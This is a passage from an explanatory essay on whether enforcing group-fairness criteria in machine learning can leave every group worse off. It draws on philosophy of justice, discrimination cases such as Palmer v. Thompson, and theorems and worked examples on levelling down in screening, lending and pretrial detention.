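They also observed the effect in COMPAS data on 5,786 defendants. They gradually tightened a constraint designed to make the classifier label equal shares of white and non-white non-reoffenders as high-risk. Inequality between groups fell, but inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. Total inequality also rose over part of the range.

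Greater inequality among white defendants doesn't by itself mean that any of them lost, since inequality can also rise when some people gain and others don't. The index also wouldn't change if everyone's benefit were halved, because each $b_i/\mu$ would stay the same. Speicher and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that group comparisons miss much of what happens to individuals, but finding out whether those individuals are worse off still requires comparing their benefits with a baseline.

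### When every prediction is right

All the harms so far involve mistakes, or loans that people can't repay. Some systems would harm people even if they never made a mistake, because their purpose is to harm them. A correct flag then has a negative value in benefit points, so higher recall makes every group worse off.

The best-known illustration is a satire, *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), about a fictional company that turns elderly people into food. Its algorithm picks out people who look older than 60 and have few social connections, and drones collect them. The researchers in the story audit the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, the criteria for an ethical algorithm in a framework that was popular at the time.

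They find that the system is biased. It selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender, but much smaller shares of the other 29 combinations of race and gender, in some cases below 1%. The company's engineers respond by collecting data on 3,000 more people, "particularly women, trans people and/or people of colour". The rate for white men who are not transgender stays at 44.6%, while the rates for all the other groups rise to between 41% and 57%. This shrinks the largest gap between groups from about 44 percentage points to about 16, but it puts members of 29 groups in more danger and makes nobody safer.

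The company makes similar progress on the other two principles. For accountability, each victim has ten seconds to object, and relatives can appeal within 30 days, although the company can offer them only a replacement elderly person. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind its decision. Keyes and colleagues then have imagined critics raise the obvious objection that the audit treats the system's moral problems as faults in its data and deployment, and leaves out the question of whether killing old people is wrong in principle.

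The satire's figures are invented, so it is not evidence about real audits, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a system is ethical if it meets the three principles. A defender of fairness research could reply that few people hold that idea, and that equal error rates were only meant as one requirement among several. That reply is reasonable, but an organisation can still publish a favourable audit without discussing any other requirement.

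Some of the same satirists have since updated the joke for language models. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) mocks "pluralistic alignment", the attempt to make AI models reflect the values of many different communities. Its fictional product matches, to within four percentage points, the rate at which each community would like to kill members of each group. In a serious note, the satirists say they don't consider all alignment work evil, but they worry that treating values as a technical problem may allow harmful systems to go ahead.

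Police face recognition raises the question in practice. Much of the early criticism concerned unequal errors. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Police use a different technology, which identifies people, but similar gaps in its error rates could lead to more wrongful arrests in some groups than in others.

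Supporters of the technology think better engineering can solve this problem. McLaughlin and Castro (2020), in *The Critics Were Wrong*, a report for a US technology think tank, point to government tests in which the most accurate identification programs showed no detectable differences between demographic groups. Opponents reply that accuracy is not their main concern. Hartzog and Selinger (2018), in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, call for a ban, partly because people who suspect they are being watched behave less freely. A more accurate program would make that problem worse.

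Equal accuracy would only partly answer the complaint about wrongful arrests, because police who search for members of one group more often will also get more false matches in that group. It wouldn't answer the complaint about surveillance, which is about whether a correct match is a benefit. It may be one for a robbery victim but not for someone who has attended a protest.

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2021) argue that the usual definitions of fairness ignore the decision maker's power. These definitions require equal treatment for people of equal "merit", but merit means whatever serves the decision maker's goal, such as repaying a loan when the decision maker is a bank. They also cover only differences in how the algorithm treats people, and only differences between groups. Kasy and Abebe propose that auditors also study how an algorithm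 changes inequality in the population as a whole, and who gets to choose its objective.

In the screening programme, the health authority chooses the objective. It set the penalty for a false alarm at 3 points rather than 2, and that choice determines whether the lottery counts as harmful. The people who undergo the follow-up tests might have chosen a different number. Letting them decide wouldn't guarantee a better programme, since patients can misjudge a test as easily as officials can, but the calculation would then reflect their own values.

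## Whether equal harm is unfair or only bad

The patients and the health authority could agree on every number in the screening example, and so agree that the random screener leaves both groups worse off than no screening, but still disagree about whether it is unfair. An official might call it a bad programme that treats A and B fairly. A patient might reply that a programme this bad isn't fair to anybody, so a fairness test it passes must be faulty. If the official is right, the criteria can stay as they are and other tests can catch the harm, but if the patient is right, the criteria miss part of what they are supposed to measure.

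### What people are due

The philosopher Joel Feinberg drew the distinction behind this disagreement, between comparative and non-comparative justice, in *Noncomparative Justice* (1974). Justice means giving people what they are due, and it is comparative when what someone is due depends on other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of sharing a pie. To know how large a slice John should get, we normally have to know who else has a claim to the pie and how to share it. But if someone has already promised John the whole pie, justice is non-comparative, because we know what he is due without looking at anyone else.

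Comparative and non-comparative justice can conflict. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, several candidates deserve an academic honour about equally, but there are fewer honours than candidates. Honouring only some of them is a comparative injustice. Honouring nobody avoids that but gives every candidate less than they deserve, which is a non-comparative injustice.

Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a similar case in an American school district. A school kept a student out of the National Honor Society because of her pregnancy, marital status and living situation. After she won in court, the district cancelled the ceremony and left the programme, so no student received the honour.

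All five group-fairness criteria are comparative. When recall is 10% in both groups, members of B can't complain that the programme finds illness more often in A. Members of both groups may still have a non-comparative complaint, for example that patients are entitled to a test that finds at least 80% of cases, or that nobody should have to undergo follow-up tests assigned by lottery. A defender of the criteria can therefore accept that equal harm may be unjust to every patient, and not only bad, without being unfair between the groups.

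### Broome's account of fairness

John Broome developed the best-known theory on which fairness is purely comparative, notably in his paper *Fairness* (1990). He argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a reason to give a person some good that is also a duty owed to that person.

In *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) describe a case in which Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. Both claims are equally strong, since he promised to repay both men. If he pays Abram 10 and Benvolio 30, each gets half of what he is owed. If he instead pays them 5 and 15 and keeps the other 20, each gets a quarter, which is just as fair on Broome's theory.

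Broome also accepts the extreme case, that withholding a good from everyone is perfectly fair when their claims to it are equal. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, quotes him as writing that if all candidates receive the same quantity of a good, "fairness has been perfectly achieved", even if they get "none at all".

Broome can still say that Romeo should not keep the money. As Piller explains, Broome holds that people should satisfy claims and should do so proportionally. Only the second requirement belongs to fairness, and other moral reasons can outweigh it. Piller imagines a doctor who can treat either one patient or two others, all with equal claims. The doctor could be perfectly fair only by treating nobody, but should obviously treat somebody, even though that is unfair.

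On this account, a criterion that permits equal harm is no more defective than a thermometer that doesn't measure pressure. An engineer checking whether a boiler is safe needs to know both temperature and pressure, but making the thermometer respond to pressure wouldn't improve it. Separate measurements also help auditors, who can't tell from a poor combined score whether the programme neglects B or serves everyone badly. The two problems may need different remedies.

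In Broome's theory, however, claims belong to individuals, while the fairness criteria compare groups. An ill person presumably has a stronger claim to follow-up than a healthy one, yet the random screener gives both a 10% chance. It is therefore unfair to ill people in both groups, even though it is fair between A and B.

It also produces unequal results among people with equal claims, since it finds a few ill people in each group and misses the rest. Broome defends lotteries for scarce goods, but according to Piller he regards them as second best, because equal chances are fair in one way but the unequal results are unfair in another. A lottery makes sense when two patients equally need a single dose of medicine, but much less sense when the authority could use the patients' data to find most of those who are ill. Closing the programme, by contrast, would be perfectly fair on Broome's theory,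 because everybody would get nothing.

Many philosophers who otherwise follow Broome reject that conclusion. Wintein and Heilmann quote Brad Hooker's view that "fairness requires the greatest possible proportionate satisfaction of claims", which rules out Romeo keeping 20. They go further and argue that fairness has an absolute part as well as a comparative one. Even if Romeo pays out all he has, Abram gets 10 less than he is owed, which they consider unfair to him whatever Benvolio gets. Where the two parts conflict, they give priority to satisfying absolute claims and then stay as close to proportionality as possible.

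Not every claim is absolute in this sense. In their example, Anna worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta worked three, and the result is worth 20. Anna's fair share is 5, so she can't complain that she didn't get all 20. But she and Beta can jointly complain if they receive less than 20 in total.

Joint claims of this kind plausibly explain how a programme can be unfair to everyone. When the budget is limited, an ill member of B may have no right to any particular level of recall. But the patients of A and B together could still have a claim that the authority not waste the budget, and using the random screener would violate that claim. The claim would need a separate argument, because a general theory of fairness doesn't settle what a health authority owes its patients.

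The comparative view still has defenders. In *Fairness as comparative desert*, Wu (2022) finds several problems in Broome's theory but defends the requirement of proportion. The dispute is partly about words, because Broome and his critics agree that Romeo should pay out the full 40. They disagree about whether keeping some of it would be unfair or wrong for another reason. The wording can matter in practice, because a hospital choosing software may see only that a product has passed a fairness test.

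### Judging the criteria by their job

The argument that the criteria are defective starts from how people use them: auditors to certify systems, and developers to choose between models. A health authority that ranked screeners by the gap in recall between groups would replace the original screener with the lottery. Similarly, an inspection that passed boilers on temperature alone would be defective even if the thermometer were excellent.

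The criteria were also meant to help disadvantaged groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that researchers who measure fairness only as a difference between groups can correct only differences. If B is the disadvantaged group, a criterion by which the switch to the lottery is progress does not serve the purpose for which people adopted it.

A defender of equal opportunity can reply that this is a complaint about how people use the metric. Equal opportunity only compares recall between groups, and anyone who wants to know what share of ill people a programme finds can look at recall itself. That reply is fair for a careful analyst who checks both, but weaker when a contract or settlement makes a small gap in recall the only target.

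*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) proposes an account of what the criteria measure that explains both the complaint and the reply. Theories of distributive justice usually say how benefits and harms should be divided among individuals. One theory might require equal shares, another enough for everyone, and another the best possible position for whoever is worst off. No real system achieves such an ideal, so some people get less than they should. According to the paper, group-fairness criteria check whether these shortfalls fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Hertweck and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat the criteria as mathematical versions of egalitarianism, the view that people should have equal shares, as researchers often do.

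Hertweck and colleagues call an unfair pattern of shortfalls "structural injustice". The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term more broadly, for social structures that produce injustice even when everyone follows accepted rules. As Hertweck and colleagues use it, data from a single decision system can show signs of structural injustice.

An evaluator therefore needs both a test of justice and a comparison of groups, and neither can replace the other. Suppose every student in a set of exams deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to each member of one small group. With so few Cs, the grades as a whole look almost equal, and only a comparison of the groups reveals the bias. Suppose instead that a bank clerk decides loans by tossing a coin. Comparing the groups reveals nothing wrong, but equally deserving applicants get very different results.

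Hertweck and colleagues also consider a society where justice requires that everyone have enough, but only 1% of people do. If that 1% is spread evenly across the groups, the society has no structural injustice in their sense, though it is still far from just.

If the ideal is for the screening programme to find every ill person, each ill person it misses is a shortfall.

| | Test of justice: ill people found overall | Comparison of groups: share missed in A | Share missed in B |
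|---|---|---|---|
| Original screener | 160 of 200 | 10% | 30% |
| Random screener | 20 of 200 | 90% | 90% |
| Flag-everyone screener | 200 of 200 | 0% | 0% |

The random screener now fails a test, and the original screener's neglect of B is still visible. But the flag-everyone screener gets a perfect result, even though each group loses 700 points under the benefit scoring used earlier. The ideal was too simple because it left out false alarms. Adding a test of justice helps only if the people who choose it have already decided what counts as a benefit.

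The choice of theory also determines which figures to compare. If justice means that everybody has enough, comparing group averages can misidentify which group is worse off. Suppose people need 100 units of something to survive. In one group, 95 of 100 members have 101 units and 5 have none, for an average of about 96. In another, 95 have 99 units and 5 have 200, for an average of about 104. The second group has the higher average, but 95 of its members don't have enough. Hertweck and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the share of each group that reaches the threshold.

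Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't prevent equal harm. An organisation could equalise those shares by reducing them in every group. If this improved the comparison of groups but worsened the result on the test of justice, someone would have to decide which matters more, and they regard that as a moral question. They also urge practitioners not to treat a satisfied statistical criterion as proof of justice or fairness. On their account, the problem lies mostly in that inference. The criteria can do a limited job properly, but people have used them as if the other half of the evaluation were unnecessary.

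### Can an equal loss wrong one group?

The view that equal harm is only bad also relies on the assumption that if A and B suffer the same loss, neither has a complaint that the other lacks. Discrimination law has tested this assumption, because the traditional legal idea of equality, treating like cases alike, is comparative too. Fredman (2016), in *Substantive equality revisited*, observes that treating two individuals "equally well or equally badly" satisfies this idea, as does taking a benefit away from the better-off group.

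One of Fredman's examples is from Britain, where the government could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, objected partly because this power didn't apply to British suspects, who could be just as dangerous. The government responded with orders that restricted the liberty of both British and foreign suspects.

Her other example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). In 1962 Jackson, Mississippi, had four public swimming pools for white residents and one for black residents. After a court ruled against enforced segregation, the city desegregated its parks and other recreational facilities, but not the pools. It closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth, saying it couldn't run integrated pools safely and economically. Black residents sued to have the pools reopened to everyone.

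They lost by five votes to four. The majority held that the city had treated black and white residents identically, and that it had no duty to provide pools at all. It also rejected the argument based on the council's motives, ruling that a law isn't unconstitutional "solely because of the motivations of the men who voted for it" (quoted in Eisenberg's 1986 encyclopedia entry on the case, *Palmer v. Thompson*).

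Justices Douglas, White and Marshall each wrote a dissent, and Justice Brennan joined two of them. White argued that the city had closed the pools because of the desegregation order, and that doing so expressed an official view of black people as unfit to swim with whites. On that reading, the closure continued the insult of segregation. Eisenberg notes that two later decisions, in 1976 and 1977, undermined the majority's statement that motive is irrelevant. The Court has never overturned the judgment itself, according to the Jackson Free Press, a local newspaper.

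Deborah Brake's article *When Equality Leaves Everyone Worse Off* (2004), which Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on, develops the dissenters' point. Brake accepts that taking a benefit away from everyone can cure an inequality if the only injury was a difference in material treatment. But discrimination can also injure people's standing in society, and then taking the benefit away may make the injury worse. In Jackson, white residents or their representatives preferred, in Brake's words, "losing the benefit rather than broadening the community of persons sharing in it".

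The city withdrew four pools from white residents and one from black residents, so whites lost more pools. (The YMCA, which owned the fifth pool, kept running it for whites.) But counting pools misses the wrong done only to black residents, who learned that their neighbours would rather have no public pools than share them. That wrong is comparative because it treats one group as inferior to another, and it can occur even when rates are equal.

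Brake also discusses an equal loss that had the opposite meaning. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended marriage licences for all couples until the courts ruled. Gay and lesbian residents saw this temporary measure as support for their cause. In both places the authorities withdrew something from everyone, so the difference in meaning came from their reasons, the history and what they planned to do next.

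Both versions could arise in the screening programme. Suppose the health authority learns that the original screener misses 30% of ill people in B, and that better data would fix this. It could refuse to spend money on B and shut the programme down, or it could suspend the programme for two months while it collects the data. Recall is zero in both groups during those two months under either policy. If the programme closes, A loses 1,530 benefit points and B loses only 1,130, but B has the stronger complaint against an authority that would rather screen nobody than pay to screen B properly.

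The argument from Palmer depends on what the authority knew and why it acted, and motives are hard to prove. An authority that bought the random screener because it didn't understand statistics has harmed both groups without expressing contempt for either, so Palmer is no reason to think that equal harm is always unfair to one group.

Equal withdrawal can also hide a material difference between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a Virginia county that responded to a desegregation order by closing its public schools, while private schools for white children took their place. The Supreme Court found this unconstitutional because public money was supporting the private schools. Similarly, if many members of A but few members of B could pay for a private test, closing the public screening programme would leave B with less care, but the programme's own figures would show no gap.

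### Diagnostic or sufficient test

In practice, the disagreement is about what to do after measuring a gap. If parity is a diagnostic, a gap is a reason to investigate. Given the original screener's 20-point gap in recall, the authority would ask whether it had too little data on B or whether the illness looked different in that group. It might keep the programme running in the meantime, because both groups gain from it. If the gap were zero, the authority would still check the level of recall in each group. It would also examine how it chose the programme, given what happened in Jackson.

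If parity is a sufficient test, a system that passes is approved without further checks. The patient's complaint at the start of this section is then correct in substance, whatever one thinks of Broome, because the approval covers matters nobody has checked. Pointing out that parity only compares groups doesn't help an authority that has already bought a system that works like a lottery.

Many organisations would choose something in between by making parity a necessary condition. Hertweck and colleagues mention the option of first ruling out models that fail the fairness criterion, then choosing the one that best fulfils the chosen theory of justice. They compare this to John Rawls's theory, in which fair equality of opportunity takes priority over improving the position of the worst off.

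This is safer than relying on parity alone, but it can still leave both groups worse off. Suppose the authority requires recall to be within 5 percentage points across groups and then picks the option with the most benefit points. The original screener fails the recall requirement. The random screener and the flag-everyone screener both score below zero, so the authority chooses no screening, and both groups lose a programme that was helping them.

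The result changes if the authority can lower the threshold in B, which raises recall there to A's 90% and benefits B without making A worse off. Equalised odds would still require the authority to reject this version, because the false-alarm rate would be 20% in B and 10% in A. With no other options, it would again screen nobody.

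## How enforcing a fairness criterion can lower results for both groups

When an authority closes a useful programme to satisfy a fairness rule, the rule causes the loss, because the programme would otherwise have stayed open. This differs from buying a screener that selects at random, which is a bad screener whether or not anyone measures its fairness.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means reducing a gap by making a better-off group worse off without benefiting anyone else. In the extreme case every group loses, as A and B do when the programme closes. The levelled-down screener is a milder case, in which the authority would equalise recall by withdrawing 20 of the 90 correct flags in A. A levelled-up screener would instead leave A unchanged and lower the threshold in B.

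| | Original | Levelled-down | Levelled-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people found in A | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Ill people found in B | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| False alarms in A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms in B | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Benefit points for A | 1,530 | 1,130 | 1,530 |
| Benefit points for B | 1,130 | 1,130 | 1,260 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 220 | 240 | 290 |

The levelled-down screener gives A and B identical figures, so it passes all five criteria, but A has lost 400 points and B has gained nothing. Economists would call it Pareto-dominated, because the original screener is better for A and no worse for B. Both groups still do better than with no screening, so A's complaint depends on taking the original screener as the baseline.

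Withdrawing only correct flags is a simplification. A real screener can't reliably separate correct flags from false alarms, so it would withdraw some false alarms too. But the original screener raises 90 false alarms in A, and removing all of them would recover only 270 of the 400 points.

A loss for the better-off group isn't always levelling down. If the clinics could follow up only 340 people, the number that the original screener flags, extra appointments for B would have to come from A. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise only losses that don't make another group's gain possible. Yang and colleagues use "levelling down" more loosely, for any case where a fairness requirement makes one or both groups worse off.

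A single repair can include both useful changes and levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white ones. Its developers first move some of the Black patients about whom the system is least certain from "low risk" to "high risk". This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms, and the developers stop when there are too many false alarms. If a gap in recall remains, they can close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This second step finds no additional cancers, and it leaves some white patients with cancer without follow-up.

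### Why the cheapest repair moves both groups

Developers take the second step because they usually look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies the fairness criterion. The levelled-down screener makes 20 more wrong decisions than the original, and the levelled-up screener makes 70 more. A developer who had to equalise recall and judged the two screeners by accuracy would level down, although levelling up is worth 530 more benefit points.

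Most developers have more than two options, because they can move each group's threshold by any amount. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out the best choice in 2017 for decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. They assumed that detaining someone who would otherwise commit a violent crime is worth 1, and that every detention costs $c$. If $p$ is the defendant's risk of committing such a crime, the expected value of detention is

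$$p - c$$

With no fairness constraint, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is at least $c$, whatever their group. Under demographic parity or predictive equality, the best rule generally uses a different threshold for each group. A court might detain white defendants whose risk is above 10%, but detain black defendants only if their risk is above 20%. The thresholds generally still differ if the criterion allows a small gap in false-alarm rates.

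Both thresholds usually move because reversing a decision loses the least value for people close to the threshold. Flagging someone whose risk is almost exactly $c$ gains or loses almost nothing, and the loss from a reversal grows as the cases become clearer. Suppose a developer has to close a gap of 20 flags between two groups, and that in each group the first reversal loses 1 unit of value, the second loses 2, and so on. Making all 20 reversals in the worse-off group (levelling up) loses 210 units, while making ten in each group loses only 110. The developer therefore adds ten flags in the worse-off group and withdraws ten in the other, which leaves both groups with ten fewer flags than levelling up would.

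Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that many other methods have the same effect without setting thresholds explicitly. Maximising accuracy under a parity constraint favours changing the classifier's least confident decisions, and both groups include people who received such decisions.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the losses with data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County. They set every rule to detain 30% of the defendants. A single threshold would have detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who were not arrested for a violent crime in the following two years, it would have detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

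| Requirement | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |

The number of detainees was fixed, so jailing one more white defendant meant releasing one more black defendant. This isn't levelling down in the strict sense. But the additional crimes also have victims, who may belong to either group, so comparing detention rates leaves out part of what each group gains or loses.

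### What the best possible fair classifier does

Faults in a trained classifier, such as overfitting in image models, can lower results for every group. Yang and colleagues exclude such faults by studying the classifier that would have the lowest possible expected loss if its developer knew everything about the population. Any decline in results must then come from the fairness requirement itself. Their theorems cover demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, with or without a tolerance for differences between groups. Each criterion equalises a particular rate across groups, and the "advantaged" group is the one whose rate is higher before the criterion is enforced.

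Whether both groups can lose depends on whether the classifier may use group membership in its decisions (attribute-aware) or not (attribute-blind). Medicine often permits attribute-aware classifiers because a patient's sex can affect the course of a disease. In lending, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires attribute-blind classifiers, whose decisions may not explicitly depend on race or gender.

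An attribute-aware classifier can set a separate threshold for each group. Yang and colleagues prove that the best such classifier never lowers the threshold for the advantaged group and never raises it for the disadvantaged group. As a result, the advantaged group's rate never rises and the disadvantaged group's rate never falls. Tightening the tolerance never reverses either change.

Precision in the disadvantaged group, by contrast, falls or stays the same, because the people admitted by the lower threshold are less likely to be qualified than those above the old one. Yang and colleagues warn that the additional defaults can hurt the group by making all its members look riskier to lenders.

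Both groups can lose benefit points even when their rates move in opposite directions. Suppose a screener already flags everyone whose risk of illness is above the break-even point of about 13%, which gives each group the highest total possible with the available data. If enforcing equal opportunity means flagging 100 more people in B, each with a 10% risk, B loses 70 points. If it also means no longer flagging 100 people in A, each with a 16% risk, A loses 68. These changes raise B's recall and lower A's, as the theorem requires.

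The effect of lowering the threshold in B depends on where it starts. A screener that maximised accuracy would flag only people with a risk above 50%. Lowering its threshold in B would at first add people whose risk is well above the break-even point, so B would gain.

An attribute-blind classifier must give the same decision to any two people with the same features, so it can't raise one group's threshold and lower the other's. It can only become stricter towards people whose features are typical of the advantaged group, or more lenient towards people whose features are typical of the disadvantaged group. Some people, whom Yang and colleagues call "masked" candidates, have features typical of the other group, so a correction meant for that group also affects them.

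For example, an employer might be choosing from two groups of 100 people, able to see only whether each person has a certificate. In group 1, 60 people have a certificate, and in group 0, 20 do. In both groups, 55% of the holders and 10% of the others are qualified. The most accurate rule is to select all holders, which gives selection rates of 60% and 20%. To meet a fairness criterion, the employer then has to cut the gap between these rates from 40 percentage points to 20.

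| Rule | Selected in group 1 | Selected in group 0 | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select all holders | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| Reject half of the holders | 30% | 10% | 4 |
| Accept all holders and half of the others | 80% | 60% | 48 |

Rejecting 40 certificate holders turns away 22 qualified people and 18 unqualified ones, so it adds only 4 errors. Accepting 60 people without certificates lets in 54 unqualified people and 6 qualified ones, which adds 48 errors. An employer who wants accuracy will therefore reject half of the holders, which halves the selection rate in both groups. The 20 holders in group 0 are masked candidates, and ten of them are rejected because certificates are more typical of group 1. If the employer had to remove the gap entirely, selecting nobody would be the most accurate way to do it.

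Yang and colleagues' theorem generalises this comparison. For each set of features $x$, we can calculate a price for narrowing the gap by changing the decision:

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{\eta(x)-c}{\nu(x)}$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the chance that a person with features $x$ is qualified, and $c$ is the threshold without a fairness constraint. $\nu(x)$ measures how much more typical the features are of group 1 than of group 0, and it is negative if they are more typical of group 0. In the example, $c$ is 0.5, and $\nu$ is 1 for holders and −2/3 for the others. The ratio $(\eta(x) - c)/\nu(x)$ is therefore 0.05/1 = 0.05 for rejecting holders and −0.4/(−2/3) = 0.6 for accepting the others. The second ratio is twelve times the first, which matches the error counts of 48 and 4.

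If the performance lost per unit of narrowing the gap is never higher on the advantaged group's side than on the disadvantaged group's side, the best fair classifier narrows the gap only by rejecting more people. Neither group's rate can rise, and both can fall. If the losses on the disadvantaged group's side are all lower, the classifier narrows the gap only by accepting more people, and neither group's rate can fall. When the two sides' losses overlap, the outcome depends on the details of the population, and a group's rate may fall under a loose tolerance but rise under a tighter one.

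The certificate example can also end in levelling up. If 90% of holders and 45% of the others were qualified, rejecting half of the holders would add 32 errors, while accepting half of the others would add 6. The employer would therefore accept half of the others, which would raise selection rates to 80% in group 1 and 60% in group 0. Precision would fall from 90% to 79% in group 1 and from 90% to 60% in group 0.

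In the original example, letting the employer use group membership would protect group 0 but wouldn't necessarily help it. The employer could reject 20 certificate holders from group 1 alone, which would bring the selection rates to 40% and 20% and add 2 errors. Accepting 20 people without certificates from group 0 would add 16 errors. The employer would choose the first option, so group 1 would lose 20 places and group 0 would gain none. This is levelling down in the strict sense, and it is consistent with Yang and colleagues' result for attribute-aware classifiers.

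These theorems concern ideal classifiers and don't show how often real populations meet the conditions under which both groups lose. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly warn that, in practice, if a classifier can't reliably infer people's groups, a method that narrows the gap may do so by lowering or raising the results for everyone, with no guarantee of which.

### Tightening the tolerance step by step

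In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2020) tested whether a smaller tolerance is always at least as good for the disadvantaged group by following the decisions about each person as the tolerance shrinks. They measured a group's welfare by its selection rate, the share of its members who receive a positive decision. This measure counts every positive decision as a benefit, but they note that one could change the definition to allow for harmful ones.

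The classifier was a support vector machine, a standard method that draws a boundary between two classes and penalises points that lie on the wrong side or too close to it. The fairness constraint limited the covariance between people's group membership and their position relative to the boundary. Researchers often use this covariance as a stand-in for parity because it is easier to compute with, so a tolerance of 0.05 does not mean a gap of 5 percentage points.

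As the fairness tolerance shrinks, the decision boundary shifts gradually, but decisions change only when it passes someone. Until then, the classifier meets a stricter fairness constraint and does worse on its training objective, while everyone gets the same decision as before. Some shifts take a positive decision away from one person without giving one to anyone else. That person's group is then worse off, the other group is no better off, and the classifier does worse on the objective the developer trained it for.

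Hu and Chen use this to prove that a decision maker who always prefers the fairer of two such classifiers violates the Pareto principle, under which a planner should prefer one option to another if everyone concerned does. Here, everyone concerned means the two groups and the developer. The certificate example is the same kind of counterexample, since halving both selection rates narrows the gap but lowers both groups' welfare and makes the employer's decisions less accurate.

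The theorem is a reason to reject the rule "fairer is always better", but it doesn't show how often the rule fails. Hu and Chen's experiment suggests that tightening the tolerance often has the effect its supporters want. They used the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and imagined that a lender used the predictions to decide who gets credit. The constraint began to affect the classifier at a tolerance of about 0.175. As the tolerance shrank further, women generally received more positive decisions and men fewer.

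The trend had exceptions, and some steps lowered welfare for both women and men. A classifier with a tolerance near 0.015 was Pareto-dominated by one with a tolerance near 0.045, so a developer who insisted on the smaller tolerance would have made both groups worse off than necessary. Both classifiers were subject to a fairness constraint, so the result is evidence only against tightening the tolerance too far on this dataset. The general trend suggests that women would have done worse with no constraint.

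A developer can find such points before choosing a tolerance. Hu and Chen give an algorithm that calculates both groups' welfare at every tolerance from 0 to 1, in about the time it takes to train one ordinary classifier of this type.

### When parity makes accuracy less profitable

So far we have assumed that the developer's ability to tell qualified people from unqualified ones is fixed. In practice, improving accuracy costs money, and a fairness rule can change how much the developer spends on it. Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022), in *'Un'Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, argue that this change in spending can leave everyone worse off, including the group the rule is supposed to protect.

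In the model, a bank gains from each borrower who repays and loses from each one who defaults. Applicants belong to a "regular" group or a "protected" group. The bank chooses how much effort $s$ to put into learning, such as collecting data and improving its models. In each group, the scores of bad applicants are spread evenly from 0 to $1-\gamma s$, and the scores of good applicants from $\gamma s$ to 1. If the bank makes no effort, the two ranges are identical and the scores are useless. As effort increases, the ranges separate at a rate $\gamma$.

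The central assumption is that $\gamma$ is smaller for the protected group, so the bank learns less about that group from the same effort. Fu and colleagues checked this on 3,776 loan applications from Prosper, a crowdfunding platform. Their best algorithm predicted repayment correctly for 73% of men and 65% of women.

The paper then compares two legal rules. Equal treatment, which it describes as the current legal requirement in the United States, means one threshold for both groups. Equal opportunity requires the bank to accept the same share of good applicants from each group. The scores of the protected group's good applicants are more spread out, so the bank can meet that requirement only by setting a lower threshold for that group, which also lets in more of its bad applicants.

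Equal opportunity reduces the bank's return on learning. When the bank's scores improve, it can lower its thresholds and lend to more people. Under equal opportunity, it has to lower the protected group's threshold faster than the regular group's, and the extra defaults use up part of the profit. Fu and colleagues compare the rule to a tax on learning. They prove that the bank never puts in more effort under equal opportunity than under equal treatment, and that it earns less profit. Fewer good applicants from the regular group get loans.

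The protected group's lower threshold helps its good applicants, but worse scores make the bank more cautious towards everybody. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how risky it is to lend to the protected group as a whole. We can express that risk as the ratio of the bank's expected gain from the group's good applicants to its expected loss from the bad ones.

The table below applies Fu and colleagues' formulas to invented numbers. Scores in the protected group separate 80% as fast as those in the regular group. The cost of learning is set so that, under equal treatment, the bank chooses the same effort in both markets.

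| | Equal treatment, either market | Equal opportunity, ratio 0.95 | Equal opportunity, ratio 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning effort | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Recall, regular group | 56% | 52% | 33% |
| Recall, protected group | 50% | 52% | 33% |

In the safer market, equal opportunity works roughly as its supporters expect, raising the protected group's recall by about 2 points. In the riskier market, the bank cuts its effort by almost a third, and good applicants from both groups are much less likely to get a loan. With these numbers, the protected group is worse off when the ratio is below about 0.93. Fu and colleagues also prove that equal opportunity lowers precision in the protected group in both kinds of market.

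Besides equal opportunity, any other rule that lowers the protected group's threshold relative to the regular group's also reduces the effort in this model. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (July 2026) cites the finding as a demonstration that parity requirements can make everyone worse off by weakening firms' incentive to invest in accuracy.

The finding depends on strong assumptions. Yang and colleagues point out that the model assumes uniformly distributed scores. A more important limitation is that the bank can invest only in general accuracy, which always improves both groups' scores in the same proportion. Real lenders can also spend money on better data about one group. Fu and colleagues' profit formulas imply that, at any given level of general effort, a small increase in the protected group's $\gamma$ raises the bank's profit more under equal opportunity than under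 equal treatment. A parity rule could therefore discourage investment in general accuracy and still encourage a lender to learn more about the protected group, which it understands least.

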